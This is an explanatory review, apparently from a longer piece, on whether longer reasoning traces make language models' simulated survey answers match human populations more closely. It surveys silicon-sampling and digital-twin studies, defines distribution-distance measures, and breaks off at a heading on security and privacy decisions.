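# Does more reasoning make language models answer more like human populations?

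## Simulated respondents and reasoning budgets

Silicon sampling uses a language model's answers in place of human survey responses. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks it a survey question, repeats this for many described people and tallies the answers as a pollster would. Psychologists and economists use similar methods to predict how people will behave in experiments or choose between gambles. Many models can now write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the question before answering, and users can ask for a longer or shorter one. It is not obvious whether a longer trace brings the answers closer to those of real people.

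The survey company Verasight tried a version of this in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025). The team used interviews with 1,500 American adults to write a short persona for each one, such as a 39-year-old Hispanic man in Florida with some college education, a moderate who leans Republican. The model had to pick one of five responses to say whether each person approves of the job Donald Trump is doing as president, and the team compared the totals with those people's real answers. In the company's first study, which did not ask for reasoning, the simulated figure for Trump's approval was off by about 4 percentage points. For the second study, the team told the model to think through each trait step by step and added each person's voting record to the persona. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 both did worse on this question than the model in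 the first study. GPT-5 did worst when the persona also included the person's view of Trump's tariffs.

This result is weak evidence against reasoning because the voting records were added together with the step-by-step instruction, so either could have caused the change. The prompt also told the model to return only the text of the chosen response, and GPT-4o has no separate place to write a trace, so it may have produced no reasoning at all. The effect also varied by question. The set-up that did worst on Trump's approval did best on voting intention for Congress, where it came within one point of the human result, but it was 11.3 points off on immigration.

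### What silicon sampling is for, and how accurate it is

The main attraction of simulated respondents is cost. Fewer people answer surveys than before, so pollsters have to contact more people. Tewari, in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, cites one provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Models also make some studies possible that would be hard or unethical with people, such as asking the same respondent hundreds of questions without fatigue, or testing reactions to a harmful situation. By October 2026, the computer scientist Ben Recht could point to several sought-after startups and hundreds of research papers in this area, though in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026) he still doesn't understand why anyone thinks simulating respondents is a good idea.

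The most prominent recent test came from the Pew Research Center in September 2026. Pew used digital twins, which are models conditioned on data about one person. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concluded that surveys of these twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

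In an earlier academic study, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each twin by giving GPT-4.1, an OpenAI chat model, one person's answers to 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. They ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes that they had registered in advance. On average, a twin's answer differed from the person's by about a quarter of the answer scale, which gives an accuracy of 75%. Random answers would have scored 63%, and personas built from demographic facts alone did about as well as the full twins.

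The extra personal data helped tell people apart. Across participants, the correlation between twins' answers and people's answers averaged 0.2, which is low but higher than demographic personas achieved. A conventional statistical model would have needed answers from about 180 participants in the actual study to match that correlation. The personal data did not improve estimates of population averages. The twins' average answer was typically off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking ten randomly chosen people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, a pattern called variance compression that appears in most studies of simulated respondents.

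Verasight's later tests are consistent with this, although the company sells surveys of real people and has an interest in the result. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that a twin system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as expected if the error comes from the model and not from chance in the sample. After the November 2026 midterms, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared both methods with the results of 14 races. Synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (a root-mean-square figure, which gives large misses extra weight), against 6.4 for polling averages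 from the same day. This gap is modest, and 14 races is a small sample.

A simulated public can have the right share of people in favor of gun control and the right share in favor of lower taxes, but be wrong about which people hold both views. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that the usual scores do not test for this, because they compare one question at a time. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared how 52 attitudes relate to one another in 28 models and in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They found that synthetic personas distort these relationships.

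Recht distinguishes forecasting from measurement, which explains part of the disagreement. An election forecast can be right whatever its method, because it can be checked against the ballot count. There is no such count for a poll that claims to measure what people think. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction, and cites new work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which they predicted the outcomes of randomized trials surprisingly well. He also finds it puzzling that models can match the average answer of a demographic group while showing no diversity within it.

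### Three tasks that look alike

Part of that puzzle comes from differences in how researchers question the model. They can ask it to state how a population divides, for example "62% approve, 38% disapprove", which yields a verbalized distribution. They can ask it to answer as a described person and count the answers over many personas or repeated calls, which yields a sampled distribution. Or they can ask for the model's own answer, without assigning it a persona.

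The same model can give very different results on the first two tasks. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, put 100 questions from Pew surveys to GPT-4o. When the model answered as 100 different personas, the distance between its totals and the real ones was 0.46, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When it stated the distribution in a single call, the distance was 0.22. Giving the personas the same demographic make-up as Pew's respondents did not close the gap. The main problem was repetition. Thousands of real people fit a description like the moderate Floridian's, and they disagree with one another, but GPT-4o returned the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the persona-question pairs that the team tested.

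In an even simpler test, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. Over five such tasks, telling the model to reason step by step lowered the average distance from the target only from 0.52 to 0.43. Giving it a sampling procedure to follow did no better, at 0.48, because the procedure needs a random number and the model is bad at producing one. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. Asking the model to state the distribution brought the distance down to 0.03, but the prompt already contained the target, so the model only had to repeat it. The Pew questions are better evidence because their prompt did not supply the answer.

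Results on the third task can differ from results on the first in another way. Suppose a researcher offers a choice between $50 for certain and a coin flip for $120. The flip is worth $60 on average, so expected-value maximization favors it. That makes it the normative answer, meaning the one a formal standard prescribes regardless of what people do. A model might choose the flip every time. If asked what people would do, the same model might correctly predict that most take the sure $50, even though its own choices look nothing like a human population's. A finding about one of these tasks therefore may not apply to another, and a claim that reasoning makes a model "more human" or "less human" means little unless we know which task the model was doing.

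### Kinds of model, and ways to change how much they reason

The model's training also matters. A base model has only learned to predict text, and it continues whatever text it is given. A chat model, such as GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, has been trained further to follow instructions, and by default it answers without a long trace. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3, has learned to write long traces, usually through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check, like those in mathematics and programming. Newer products often combine chat and reasoning in one model. Most of the models studied so far are older than the leading models of late 2026.

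Training can change how varied a model's answers are, even without asking the model to reason. Jang and colleagues used sampling tasks like the one with A and B to test OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The average distance from the target was 0.24 for the base model. It rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, to 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The final stage resembles the training that produces reasoning models, but it increased the distance least.

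It is risky to compare a reasoning model with a chat model and credit the difference to reasoning. In its first report on synthetic samples, Verasight mentions that o3 and GPT-5 reproduced a poll less well than GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model. The cause may be the longer reasoning traces, the training that came with them, or something else OpenAI changed between releases. A cleaner experiment varies only how much a single model reasons, and there are four common ways to do that.

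The oldest method is chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to reason step by step. It is easy to try and works on any model that follows instructions. But it also changes the wording of the prompt, and models' survey answers are sensitive to wording. As the Verasight case suggests, it may also fail to produce any reasoning if the rest of the prompt doesn't allow for it.

Some models let users turn the reasoning trace on or off. The question and the model's weights stay the same, so a difference in the answers is easier to attribute to the trace. However, comparing only two settings cannot show whether a little reasoning helps but a lot hurts.

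Researchers set a token ceiling or an effort level for finer control. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a ceiling caps the number of tokens in the trace. An effort level such as "low" or "high" leaves the exact length to the model. Switches, ceilings and effort levels are all forms of reasoning budget, the amount of reasoning a user requests. Realized reasoning tokens are the ones the model actually writes, and there can be far fewer of them than requested.

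The most forceful method extends the reasoning trace past the point where the model would have stopped. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the researcher's software replaces the marker with a word such as "Wait", and the model continues. This gives direct control over length, but it requires access to the text during generation, which usually means using a model that researchers can run themselves. If the answers get worse, the cause may be the extra reasoning or the unnatural way of getting it.

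### Two expectations

It is reasonable to expect more reasoning to help. Morris and colleagues added their step-by-step instruction because predicting an attitude means combining many facts about a person, and stepwise reasoning helps models with similar problems. A reasoning trace also lets a model go through several viewpoints before it gives numbers. Without one, it may report the first opinion it generates as if everyone held it.

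Early evidence on whether more reasoning makes models answer more like human populations is mixed. *SimBench* (2025), a large benchmark that scores models on predicting how groups of people respond, found that this ability has a correlation of 0.94 across models with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult academic questions. However, giving models more computation when answering did not improve the results, and the best model scored 40.8 out of 100. One possible explanation is that SimBench scores depend on what a model knows about people, and longer reasoning does not add to that knowledge.

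The opposite expectation is that reasoning replaces a quick human judgement with a calculated answer. It draws on dual-process theory, a family of ideas in psychology that Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The theory holds that people think both through fast, automatic intuition and through slow, effortful deliberation. In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If intuition produces much of what people say in surveys and experiments, a model that always does the arithmetic won't reproduce those answers. This hypothesis about people is disputed. Some psychologists doubt that thinking divides so neatly, and some people get the bat-and-ball problem right on first impulse. The theory also doesn't imply that a model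 answering without a reasoning trace is using intuition, or that a model with one is deliberating as a person would.

Both expectations could be correct, for different tasks. A model asked to predict how a population will answer can use its trace to work out that most people will say 10 cents. A model asked for its own answer has no reason to say 10 cents once it has found the right price. The effect is hardest to predict when a model answers as a described person, because it may use the trace to work out what that person would say, or to solve a problem that the person would never have stopped to solve.

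## How closeness to a human population is measured

Suppose a survey question has three ordered responses, and 60% of people agree, 30% are neutral and 10% disagree. Without a reasoning trace, a model answers 75%, 20% and 5%. With a trace, the same model answers 95%, 5% and 0%, which is much further from the human distribution. A test that compares only the most common answer would pass both versions, since both favor "agree". Detecting the difference requires a measure that uses all three shares.

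### Distances between distributions

The simplest measure is total variation distance (TVD). If P(i) is the share of people who chose option i, and Q(i) is the model's share, then

TVD(P,Q) = ½ Σᵢ |P(i) − Q(i)|

Total variation distance (TVD) is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for their distribution to match the human one, so it runs from 0 to 1. Without reasoning, the model in the example is off by 15, 10 and 5 percentage points, which gives a TVD of 0.15. With reasoning, the TVD is 0.35.

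Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) comes from information theory. It compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JSD(P,Q) = ½ Σᵢ P(i) log₂[P(i)/M(i)] + ½ Σᵢ Q(i) log₂[Q(i)/M(i)], where M = ½(P + Q)

An older measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares P with Q directly. It becomes infinite when the model never gives an answer that some people gave, as happens with "disagree" in the reasoning version. JSD avoids this by averaging P and Q, and it stays between 0 and 1. In the example, JSD is 0.02 without reasoning and 0.15 with it. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which would be 0.14 and 0.39, so comparing results across papers requires knowing which of the two each one uses. The choice between TVD and JSD usually matters less. *SimBench* found a correlation of 0.92 between them in a check on some of its models.

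Neither measure takes the order of the options into account. Moving a person from "agree" to "neutral" costs as much as moving them to "disagree". Wasserstein distance counts how far the answers have to move:

W(P,Q) = Σₖ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

Here F_P(k) is the share of people who chose option k or any option before it, F_Q(k) is the same share for the model, and the sum runs over every option except the last. The distance is in steps along the scale, so values from a three-point question and a ten-point question are not directly comparable. In the example, the distance is 0.20 steps without reasoning and 0.45 with it.

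The variance ratio measures only spread. Number the options 1, 2 and 3, and divide the variance of the model's answers by the variance of people's answers:

Variance ratio = Var(Q) / Var(P)

A ratio below 1 means variance compression. The human variance in the example is 0.45. The model's variance is 0.31 without reasoning and about 0.05 with it, which gives ratios of 0.69 and 0.11. A model can have a ratio of 1 and still answer differently from the humans. For example, its ratio would be 1 if it reversed the human shares to 10/30/60.

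### What counts as a good score

It is hard to say whether a TVD of 0.15 is good without something to compare it with. *SimBench* uses a uniform guess, U, which gives every option the same share:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P,Q) / TVD(P,U))

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In the example, TVD(P,U) is 4/15, or about 0.27, so the model scores 43.75 without reasoning and −31.25 with it. With reasoning, the model picks the right majority answer, but its predicted shares are less accurate than a uniform guess.

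| Measure | Without reasoning (75/20/5) | With reasoning (95/5/0) | Uniform guess | Everyone agrees (100/0/0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVD | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| JSD | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance ratio | 0.69 | 0.11 | 1.48 | 0 |
| S | 43.75 | −31.25 | 0 | −50 |

Whether the reasoning version beats the uniform guess depends on the measure. It does worse on TVD and JSD, but slightly better on Wasserstein distance because most of its misplaced answers are only one step from where they should be, while the uniform guess puts too many people at the far end of the scale.

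This also happens with real data. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. When the base models answered as interviewees, their combined answers beat a uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 on TVD.

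The uniform baseline also causes problems when people split evenly or nearly evenly. If people split 34/33/33 and a model answers 36/32/32, its TVD is only 0.02, but a uniform guess is closer, so the model scores −200. If people split exactly evenly, calculating S would require dividing by zero. SimBench therefore calculates its reported scores by dividing by the average TVD(P,U) across a dataset. If that average were 0.335, the figure for SimBench's questions about general populations, the two versions in the earlier example would score about 55 and −4 instead of 43.75 and −31.25. Their order stays the same, but the score for a single question depends on the other questions in the dataset.

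A second baseline assigns everyone the most common answer. Its TVD is the share of people who chose something else, which is 0.40 in the example. On a yes-or-no question where 95% of people say yes, the TVD is 0.05, so a model that always says yes gets an S of 89. A model whose answers never vary can score very well on questions where people mostly agree. If a study uses many such questions, reasoning could make answers more uniform without lowering the score much.

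The most demanding baseline is the pooled human distribution, meaning the answers of the whole population. It matters when a model has to predict a particular group. Suppose the 60/30/10 split comes from people under 30, and the whole country splits 50/35/15. Copying the published national figures gives a TVD of 0.10 for the under-30s. The model without reasoning has a TVD of 0.15, so it predicts this group less accurately than the national figures do, even though it comfortably beats a uniform guess.

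In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) ran this comparison on a question about recent life events from a large American election survey. Using the national percentages as the estimate for each of 30 demographic groups missed the groups' real percentages by 4.85 points on average. Personas that stated how likely they were to choose each option missed by 6.08 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.09 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Personas that picked their answers missed by more than 11 points with both models. Doudkin has a commercial interest in synthetic panels, and this result goes against it.

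The models' predictions captured some of the differences among groups. For a typical option, the correlation between predicted and real differences was 0.79 for Claude and 0.86 for Gemini, although Doudkin chose groups that differed a lot, which tends to raise such correlations. The main problem was the level of the predicted probabilities. After a correction based on real answers from ten of the groups, the stated probabilities were off by 4.42 and 2.77 points for the remaining groups, less than the national table was. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a model can do worse than the pooled baseline and still contain useful information.

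### Matching the average but missing the spread

Many studies compare only averages, and a model can get an average right without resembling the population. Suppose people are polarized on a five-point question and split 35/10/10/10/35. Their average answer is 3. A model that answers 5/20/50/20/5 also averages 3, so comparing means shows no error, even though most people chose an endpoint and half of the model's answers are at the midpoint. The TVD is 0.60 and the variance ratio is 0.27. Giving everyone the average answer would also match the mean, which makes it a good baseline for any study that reports only means.

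A model can also match the total spread of a population's answers while getting the spread within each group wrong. Suppose half of a population are Democrats, 70% of whom approve of a policy, and half are Republicans, 30% of whom approve. Overall approval is 50%. A model that has every Democrat approve and every Republican disapprove also gets 50%, and its variance ratio is 1. Every measure described so far would show a perfect match for the whole population, even though the TVD within each party is 0.30.

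Models that have learned to follow instructions tend to exaggerate the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the TVD between each pair of six demographic groups, both for real people and for the people the models simulated. The instruction-following versions made the groups about twice as different as they really were. The base versions made them about 30% too similar, but were better at ranking the pairs by how much they differed. Pew's digital twins showed the same exaggeration. A study of reasoning should therefore report results within groups as well as for the whole population.

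### Verbalized, sampled and token-based distributions

All these measures need a distribution from the model, and how researchers get it can matter more than which measure they choose. Besides verbalized and sampled distributions, they can use token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. If the options are labelled A, B and C, researchers with access to these probabilities can see how likely each letter is from one call.

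Token probabilities work reasonably well for base models. For models trained to follow instructions, *SimBench* found that verbalized distributions did better than token probabilities in every case it tested, and that token probabilities often scored far below a uniform guess. Token probabilities can also depend on where an option appears in the list. When a model reasons first, it often settles on an answer before it reaches the letter, so the probabilities at that point may reflect the conclusion of one trace. To get the model's full distribution, a researcher would have to average over many traces.

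Sampled distributions require many calls and always include some chance error. Over 100 calls, even a model that drew perfectly from a 50/50 split would miss it by an average TVD of about 0.04. Jang and colleagues found far larger errors in July 2026. On the Pew questions, the TVD was 0.46 for GPT-4o's personas and 0.22 for its verbalized distributions. Sampling was less accurate even where the model seemed to know little about public opinion, with a TVD of 0.49 against 0.34 on the 25 questions it described worst.

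Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more random, helps very little. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, its token probabilities made A more than a million times as likely as B. Getting a 70/30 split from those odds would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2. Changing the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls helped more. On the Pew questions, it reduced the TVD to 0.36, still well above that of the verbalized distributions.

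With the step-by-step prompt, which had helped only slightly, GPT-4o had to go through the steps silently and give only the result, so that finding is little evidence about written reasoning. The sampling procedure did produce written steps. GPT-4o had to write a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.70. All its numbers fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. In a harder task with five unequal options, its answer agreed with the number it had just written only 20% of the time, so writing out a correct procedure doesn't ensure that the model follows it.

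Newer models have the same weakness, though to different degrees. Jang and colleagues gave five sampling tasks to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. The TVD was above 0.20 in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task. When the models wrote a list of 20 answers in one call, the TVD was never above 0.05. In a list, a model can use its earlier answers to balance the shares, which it can't do across separate calls.

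In tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the base version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had an average TVD of 0.27 when sampled and 0.22 when verbalized, while the instruction-following version had 0.43 and 0.19. Training had improved the model's description of public opinion but made its simulated people much less varied. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest verbalized TVD, 0.14, but Anthropic has not released a base version for comparison. Another model sorted the sampled free-text answers into categories, which adds some error.

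On questions that allow several answers, personas can vary so little that none of them chooses some of the options. Doudkin ran three such questions on several models, with up to 500 personas each. Counting each option once per model, no persona chose 66 of the 128 options. Five models answered the life-events question, and with two of them no persona reported visiting an emergency room, compared with 22% of real Americans. Asking the model directly for the population's percentages, without personas, roughly halved the average error, from 12.4 to 6.3 points.

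Verbalized distributions have limits too. On a German question that allowed at most two choices, the personas' stated probabilities for two of the models added up to between six and eight choices per person, while real people made about two. More importantly, a verbalized distribution for a whole population contains no individual respondents, so it can show how many people approve of something but not how one person's answers relate to each other.

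### Right answers from the wrong respondents

In the earlier example of gun control and lower taxes, suppose half the population favors each and nobody favors both. A model that draws the two answers independently at those rates would have a TVD of 0 on each question, but a quarter of its simulated people would favor both.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, from October 2026, proposes a test for this, called the respondent coverage gap. It treats each person's answers to 100 questions as one profile. For every real person, it finds the simulated person with the most similar profile and records the distance between them. It then takes the 95th percentile of those distances, so that the result reflects people whom the simulation covers badly, and divides by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbors:

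Respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(real → simulated) / d₉₅(real → real)

A gap of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another sample of real people would be. The study tested six models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, on two surveys of Americans. The gap ranged from 1.20 to 1.28 on the World Values Survey and from 1.28 to 1.37 on the American National Election Studies.

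A simple baseline draws each answer independently from the real percentages for that question. It scored 1.16 and 1.25, better than all six models, even though it ignores how a person's answers relate to each other. A statistical model that also used the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both were given the answers of the people they were meant to match, so their scores are useful as reference points but are not a fair standard for the six models.

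Correcting the models' answers to match the real percentages on every question reduced the gap only to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the World Values Survey, although the usual question-by-question distance was then as low as for the statistical baselines. Even some scores for correlations between questions do not detect the problem. One of them is calculated from the average answers of demographic groups, so shuffling answers among the members of a group does not change it.

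The study also reverses the comparison and measures how far simulated people are from the nearest real person. The resulting off-support ratio is above 1 when a model generates unusual people. When it is below 1 and the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated people cluster around typical profiles and leave out less typical ones.

The researchers used both measures to test reasoning effort on a smaller set of demographic groups. For GPT-5.4 nano, going from no reasoning to high effort reduced the coverage gap from 1.27 to 1.21 on the World Values Survey and from 1.39 to 1.25 on the election survey. Most of the gain came between no reasoning and low effort. The off-support ratio also fell, from 0.99 to 0.92 on the World Values Survey and from 1.19 to 1.02 on the election survey. Reasoning therefore brought this model's respondents closer to real people but also made them more typical. On the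 election survey, that mostly removed strange profiles, but on the World Values Survey it pushed the ratio below the human level. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, going from low to high effort made respondents more typical but barely changed the coverage gap.

### What each measure would register

Reasoning could make a model's answers more concentrated, move their average, or do both. To see how the measures respond, suppose people split 25/50/25/0/0 on a five-point question and a model without reasoning matches them exactly. The table shows three possible effects of turning reasoning on.

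| Measure | Sharper (5/90/5/0/0) | Shifted (0/25/50/25/0) | Both (0/5/90/5/0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer correct | Yes | No | No |
| Error in the mean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance ratio | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| TVD | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| JSD | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S | 0 | −25 | −75 |

A study that reports only means or majority answers would not detect the sharpening, and one that reports only the variance ratio would not detect the shift. TVD, JSD and S are sensitive to both changes, but a single value can't show which one occurred. Wasserstein distance is the same whether the answers are only shifted or also sharper, because in this example they have to move one step on average in both cases. Among the respondent-level measures, sharpening would tend to lower the off-support ratio and raise the coverage gap, while a large shift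 would tend to raise both.

If a model's answers are more spread out than people's before reasoning is turned on, concentrating them on fewer options could reduce every distance in the table. A lower TVD with reasoning may therefore mean that the model predicts people better, or just that it no longer spreads its answers too evenly. Reporting the mean and the variance ratio with and without reasoning helps to tell which happened.

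## Changing the reasoning budget of a single model

Giving one model the same questions with a smaller and a larger reasoning budget avoids the problems of comparing different models. It also makes small effects easier to detect, because some questions are far harder to predict than others, and comparing results on the same question removes that source of noise.

Studies that vary a single model's reasoning budget have mostly found that average scores barely change. But some of these averages combine larger changes in opposite directions, and a few measures of how well a model tells individuals apart improved.

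### A flat average on SimBench

The broadest test is *SimBench*, which puts 20 existing datasets into one multiple-choice format. Several are opinion surveys, such as Afrobarometer and the European Social Survey. In others, people chose between gambles, decided whom a self-driving car should spare, rated jokes or answered factual questions. One part has 7,167 test cases, each pairing a question with the whole population that answered it, such as American workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The other has 6,343 cases about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. The main scores cover both parts.

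The team tested 45 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They described a group to the models that follow instructions and asked for a verbalized distribution, meaning the percentage of the group that would choose each option. This tests prediction, so a model's own preferences should not matter.

The team also tested four of the models with more reasoning. It ran OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, at low and high effort, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning and with up to 4,000 reasoning tokens. It used chain-of-thought prompting for two chat models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the resulting values of S, where a perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0.

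| Model and change | First version (text) | ICLR 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low to high effort | 28.20 → 29.54 | 27.77 → 28.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning to 4,000 tokens | 40.51 → 39.46 | 40.80 → 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1, direct to step by step | 34.90 → 33.11 | 34.55 → 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct to step by step | 33.14 → 33.16 | 32.89 → 33.16 |

The text of the first version of *SimBench* did not match its results table, so there are two sets of figures. The version published at the ICLR conference is consistent, and both sets lead to the same conclusion. In the published figures, the largest change is a drop of 1.4 points. Claude's average TVD rose from 0.191 to 0.195, which means that reasoning put another 0.4% of the predicted answers in the wrong place.

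Claude's drop is statistically significant at the 5% level. For o4-mini, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 26.8 to 28.8 for low effort and 28.0 to 30.0 for high effort. These statistics treat the two settings as separate samples, so they don't use one of the main advantages of the design, which is that both settings answered the same questions. A paired test might show that o4-mini's gain is also significant. All of that gain came from the narrower groups, where its TVD fell from 0.226 to 0.214. On whole populations, its TVD was 0.234 at low effort and 0.235 at high effort.

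The chain-of-thought results are harder to interpret because the prompt changed in more than one way. The standard prompt asked for the final numbers with no intermediate steps. The step-by-step prompt told the model to think about how people in the group would reason and to consider different perspectives within it. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with the step-by-step prompt, even though these instructions seem suited to predicting disagreement.

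The flat average also hides large changes on individual datasets. These are Claude's scores on seven of them, each with about 500 questions about a whole population:

| Dataset | What people answered | No reasoning | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | American opinion surveys | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| Afrobarometer | African opinion surveys | 47.8 | 48.2 |
| European Social Survey | European opinion surveys | 44.5 | 44.4 |
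| TISP | Attitudes to science | 33.2 | 26.7 |
| NumberGame | Which numbers fit a hidden rule | 19.4 | 24.4 |
| Choices13k | Choices between gambles | 5.5 | 15.8 |
| Moral Machine | Self-driving car dilemmas | −38.2 | −56.7 |

Reasoning barely changed the scores on the three general opinion surveys in the table. It raised the score on gambles by 10 points and lowered the already poor score on the car dilemmas by 18. Judging by the published standard errors, an average over 500 questions is uncertain by roughly 2 points, so the changes on gambles and car dilemmas are unlikely to be due to chance.

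Reasoning improved Claude's predictions about the gambles, although they were still poor. This doesn't fit well with the explanation in *SimBench*, which suggests that step-by-step reasoning makes predictions too rational, because people often rely on rules of thumb. If that were the main effect, one would expect reasoning to make predictions about the gambles worse, since a model can easily calculate the normative answer and assume that people choose it. However, this result comes from one model with one budget.

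### Model size makes a bigger difference

On the same benchmark, model size matters far more than these changes in reasoning. The instruction-following versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters, 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion, a gain of about 5 points per doubling in size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 6.36 with 7 billion parameters and 27.61 with 72 billion, a gain of about 6 points per doubling.

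*SimBench* describes this trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling adds roughly the same number of points. Equal gains therefore require larger and larger increases. The trend has exceptions. Google's Gemma 3 scored 18.62 with 12 billion parameters and 18.33 with 27 billion, a difference that is not statistically significant.

This fits the earlier suggestion that SimBench scores depend on knowledge, but larger models are also better at following instructions and at turning what they know into percentages. The comparison between model size and reasoning is uneven, since the Llama models differ in size by a factor of 50 and the changes in reasoning were modest.

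### Predicting individual respondents

A population's percentages don't show whether a model can tell one person from another. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, June 2026) tested this ability with digital twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has interviewed households since 1984. Each twin answered 183 questions that the researchers had held back. The model saw 38 demographic facts about the person and, in some conditions, up to 728 further answers, either as a written summary or as the original questions and answers. The study tested three open models, with and without reasoning, in 60 combinations that produced more than 2.1 million answers.

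Like Peng and colleagues, the researchers scored the twins on accuracy and on the correlation between twins' and people's answers. A twin that always gives the typical answer can score well on accuracy, but its answers would have no correlation with people's. Even a model with no information about the person reached about 65% accuracy.

| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in correlation | Time per answer | Same weights in both modes? |
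|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | −0.8 | +0.073 | 21 times longer | No |
| Gemma 4 | −0.2 | +0.036 | 5 times longer | Yes |
| Ministral 3 | +1.6 | −0.015 | 3 times longer | No |

Across the ten matched conditions for each model, reasoning changed average accuracy by less than 2 points. It significantly raised correlation for Qwen 3 and Gemma 4. The best result came from Qwen 3 with every available answer in its original form, where reasoning raised correlation from 0.504 to 0.590.

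Gemma 4 is the most informative of the three because it used the same weights in both modes. For Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, the researchers used separate versions that the developers had trained for reasoning, so part of Qwen 3's larger gain may come from that training. However, Gemma 4's reasoning came from a prompt template, so the prompt wording again differed between modes.

Reasoning also made Gemma 4's answers more varied. Kinzinger and Hartmann's ratio of the twins' standard deviation to people's rose from 0.83 to 0.93, or roughly from 0.69 to 0.86 as a ratio of variances. This is evidence that reasoning doesn't always worsen variance compression.

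The effect of reasoning on accuracy depended on how the model received its information. With written summaries, reasoning made Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 less accurate at all five amounts of information, by up to 3.4 points, but made Ministral 3 more accurate, by 2.1 to 5.2 points. With the original answers, reasoning usually made Gemma 4 slightly more accurate and had little effect on the other two. Summaries lose detail; in one example, a woman's answer of "does not apply at all" on a six-point scale became a plain statement that she doesn't get annoyed. Reasoning can't recover the original answer from that statement, and it may lead a model to infer too much from the summary.

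Giving the models better information was also a better use of computing time than having them reason more. Going from demographic facts to all the available answers raised accuracy by 5.2 points and correlation by about 0.22 on average. Switching from summaries to the original answers raised Gemma 4's accuracy by 6.2 points and Ministral 3's by 7.2, but made the prompt about 2.8 times as long.

The gain in correlation fits with the respondent coverage gap from the previous section, which shrank when GPT-5.4 nano reasoned more. Other tests of individual prediction showed less benefit from reasoning. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), Pew's twins matched people's answers about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning. *OmniSimulator* (2026) tested how well Qwen3 models simulated users from long behavior histories, with and without reasoning. The scores were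 often nearly identical, and some models did worse with reasoning. Their reasoning traces often contained generic justifications or shallow guesses about the user, which may explain why the extra text didn't help.

### Security and privacy decisions

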